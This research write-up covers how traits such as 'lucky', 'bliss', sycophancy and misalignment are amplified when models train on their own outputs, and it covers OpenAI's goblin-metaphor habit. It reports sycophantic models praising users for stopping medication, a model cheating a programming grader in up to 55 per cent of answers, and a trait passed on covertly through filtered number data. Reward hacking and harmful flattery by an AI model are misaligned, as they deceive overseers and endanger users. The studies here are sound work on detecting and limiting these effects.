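The supervised runs were erratic when there was little data. In one setting, planting "lucky" with 24 examples and sampling 30 or 40 answers per round amplified the trait, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Results were steadier with larger samples. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, "bliss" stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

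Roe and colleagues then repeated the supervised settings that had amplified a trait, using new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the original planted model, but in only one of 170 when they planted the trait afresh. Amplification is less fragile than the second figure implies, because the fresh planting often failed and left no trait to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples lifted the planted model from the 5 per cent threshold to the 40 per cent one.

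Of the 12 cases in document training, five involved "bliss", five NVIDIA and two misalignment. On Qwen3-32B, amplification appeared with 30 documents per round and disappeared with 50. Some cases recurred with a different batch size or learning rate, so not all of them were due to chance in a single run. All of these data sets were tiny compared with pretraining data, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on web text.

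By contrast, under continued DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, "lucky" and "bliss" grew strongly over a wide range of settings, while misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Continuing from the last model's weights was not enough to cause this. Continued document training on the same model produced no significant amplification, and under supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness followed much the same pattern whether or not the researchers reset the model. Growth was reliable when training continued from the last model's weights and used preference pairs in which a newer model's answer was preferred to an older model's.

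### What the DPO design builds in

No judge compares the answers in this experiment, because the latest model's answer always wins. Let $\pi_t$ be the latest policy and $\pi_0$ the original. Given two answers, one from each, the probability that $y_1$ is the winner is

$$\frac{\pi_t(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)+\pi_t(y_2)\,\pi_0(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_t(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi_t(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right)$$

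This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $r=\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$, the same log-ratio that a self-judging policy uses when it compares itself with the original model. Anything that has become more common since the start therefore earns a reward, whether or not it improves the answer. With the latest policy as the reference, as in the continued runs, the exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

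If the two policies differ only in how often they show the trait, each round of continued training multiplies the change in the trait's log-odds by $1+1/\beta$, or 11 when $\beta=0.1$. In the reset runs, the original model is the reference and the factor is $1/\beta$, or 10. If planting raises the share of answers with the trait from 20 to 29 per cent, one more exact round would raise it to 98 per cent with continued training and 97 per cent with resets.

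Exact training would thus amplify the trait with or without resets, yet the reset runs mostly stayed flat, probably because each round was short. A round used 40 to 160 pairs, in batches of two, at a low learning rate, so it stopped far from the optimum. Such small changes add up under continued training but not under resets, as in the earlier example of the bulleted lists. Consistent with this explanation, the only reset runs that showed amplification combined a large data set with a constant learning rate, and their scores stopped rising after the second round. Resetting limited total training in these experiments, but the labels still favoured the trait, so resetting might protect less well when each round is long.

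This design shows what happens when the judge always prefers the newer style, but it doesn't measure how often judges do so in real preference training. Roe and colleagues chose it to imitate users who come to like what the current model does, and they accept that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The trait also grew when they took the losing answers from the model two rounds back, so the winners only need to show more of the trait than the losers, which don't have to come from the very first model.

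### Does amplification spoil the writing?

Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a natural safeguard, because a developer is unlikely to release a model that writes nonsense. In the supervised runs, an amplified "lucky" model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. In document training, models with amplified misalignment ended up writing short, repetitive insults.

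Incoherence doesn't always limit a trait's spread. Sycophantic models from the supervised runs stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or running up credit card debt. In most continued DPO runs, GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as coherent, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. The models' choice of next words also became more varied as the trait grew, except in the three runs where coherence collapsed, so the models weren't simply converging on one stock answer. Incoherence is probably even less likely to limit the spread of spurious features such as bullets, because a bulleted answer can be coherent.

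Bias can also grow when a model is trained only to imitate text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on professional biographies written by people, then for five rounds on biographies the model wrote itself. Each round continued from the latest weights. In one version the model continued the openings of human biographies, and in the other it wrote new biographies after seeing three examples. They measured how much the model's accuracy at recognising an occupation differed between men's and women's biographies. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25.

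| Rounds on its own text | Gender gap, human openings | MMLU, human openings | Gender gap, three examples | MMLU, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

After one round, the gap had widened in both versions, while general knowledge had barely changed. This supports the paper's claim that bias can rise before other damage becomes obvious. But training on the human biographies had already widened the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so a further rise of about the same size may be partly due to the additional training. With three examples, the gap later returned almost to its starting point as the model's knowledge fell to the level of guessing. A separate test of how often the model prefers stereotyped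 sentences showed no steady trend.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first noticed its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overly familiar, and a check of its verbal tics showed that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit is close to a purely spurious feature, because these metaphors rarely make an explanation clearer.

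The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered several personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

OpenAI then examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning by comparing the scores of outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets. OpenAI also tracked mentions of the creatures during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. It had applied the reward only with those instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

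Figures from actual use look less even. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from an OpenAI chart. Mentions rose by 3,881 per cent with the Nerdy personality, 737 per cent with Quirky, 265 per cent with Friendly and 64 per cent with the default, but fell with Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two released models, while OpenAI's analysis followed samples during training, so both can be right. In the released product, though, the habit spread mostly to the other informal personalities.

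OpenAI proposed a feedback loop to explain the continued growth. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained creature words. These words became more common in the model's outputs, which OpenAI reused as supervised data, and training on that data made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

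OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions of creatures rose again even though the model never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then gave Codex, its coding tool, an instruction not to mention animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

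### Which links did OpenAI test?

OpenAI measured some of the steps in this account directly and inferred others from their timing or from how plausible they were.

| Proposed link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Scores for outputs to the same tasks, with and without the words | Measured directly |
| The reward caused the rise under the Nerdy instructions | The rise occurred while the reward was in use | Inferred, but very likely |
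| The habit transferred to other prompts | Mentions rose together with and without the instructions | Correlation measured, cause inferred |
| Reused outputs carried the habit into GPT-5.5 | Creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised data | Inferred |
| Reused outputs made the habit grow | None beyond the same search | Conjecture |

Testing the last two links would require a training run without the reward or the reused examples, and OpenAI reported none. The fall in mentions after March doesn't test them either. Nerdy accounted for two thirds of all mentions, so if its former users then saw creatures as rarely as everyone else, the total would drop by about two thirds with no change to the model.

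### Why a habit leaves the prompt that taught it

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the transfer between prompts in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned small models on answers containing "goblin" under one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, and then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39 per cent under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

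Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its usual one. The further the state was from usual, the more confined the habit tended to stay, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier training can also affect how far a later habit spreads. After the model was fine-tuned on goblins with no system prompt, a sycophantic habit it later learned under another prompt spread more widely, and the difference in sycophancy between that prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

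The playful mentor resembles OpenAI's Nerdy personality, and the two results are more consistent than they first appear. Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins occurred under Nerdy, but a rare word can become much more frequent under every other prompt and still be far more common under the one where the model learned it.

Zhao and colleagues also confined a habit by adding a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers without a system prompt close to those of the original model. This cut Qwen3-4B's goblin rate under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61 per cent. In a reinforcement learning test on programming problems, the model cheated the grader in 42 to 55 per cent of its answers, and a similar penalty reduced this to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt. The standard KL penalty stopped the cheating too, but prevented most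 of the gain in accuracy.

### What the laboratory results predict for ChatGPT

In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, supervised copying mostly kept a trait at its level or let it fade. This suggests that reusing ChatGPT's answers would explain why goblin mentions persisted from one model to the next, but not why they became more common. For a feature to grow, something must keep favouring it, as the Nerdy reward did at OpenAI. Of the differences between the two set-ups, this active reward is the most likely to explain the growth up to GPT-5.4.

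Mentions rose in GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality. The model's training began before OpenAI found the faulty reward, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that reward was still in use. The rise could have come from the reward, the reused outputs or both, so it isn't clear that the habit outlasted its reward.

Reuse could also have added to the growth if OpenAI chose outputs with high reward scores. The reward favoured creature words, so this would make $k$ greater than 1. Roe and colleagues did not select outputs by reward in their supervised runs, so their results don't rule this out. OpenAI also doesn't say whether each release continued from the previous one's weights, a choice that made a large difference under DPO.

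The two cases also measure change differently. OpenAI reports relative changes in how often a rare word appears, while Roe and colleagues require a rise of 15 points on a 100-point scale. A word that went from 0.1 to 0.275 per cent of answers would have risen by 175 per cent but would barely change the score on their scale. Some of the "mostly idempotent" runs could therefore contain small habits that were multiplying in the same way.

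### Can filtering stop the habit?

Filtering creature words removes the examples that show the habit openly. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, found a case where a trait survived this kind of filtering. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had them continue sequences of numbers. They then discarded every output that contained anything except digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations.

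The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, whereas the untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The trait faded, as it usually did in the resets by Roe and colleagues, but it persisted through ten rounds of data that contained no words. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers picked the starting models for two of the three chains after seeing that many of their outputs passed the filter. Earlier work also suggests that the hidden transfer depends on the model producing the data and the model trained on it sharing the same base or behaving very similarly.

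When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with owls on every test prompt. So a developer who filters out a habit and finds no trace of it under one prompt should also test others. It is unknown whether the effect is strong enough to matter in a large, mixed data set like OpenAI's, and OpenAI's account doesn't include mention rates for a model trained entirely after its fixes.
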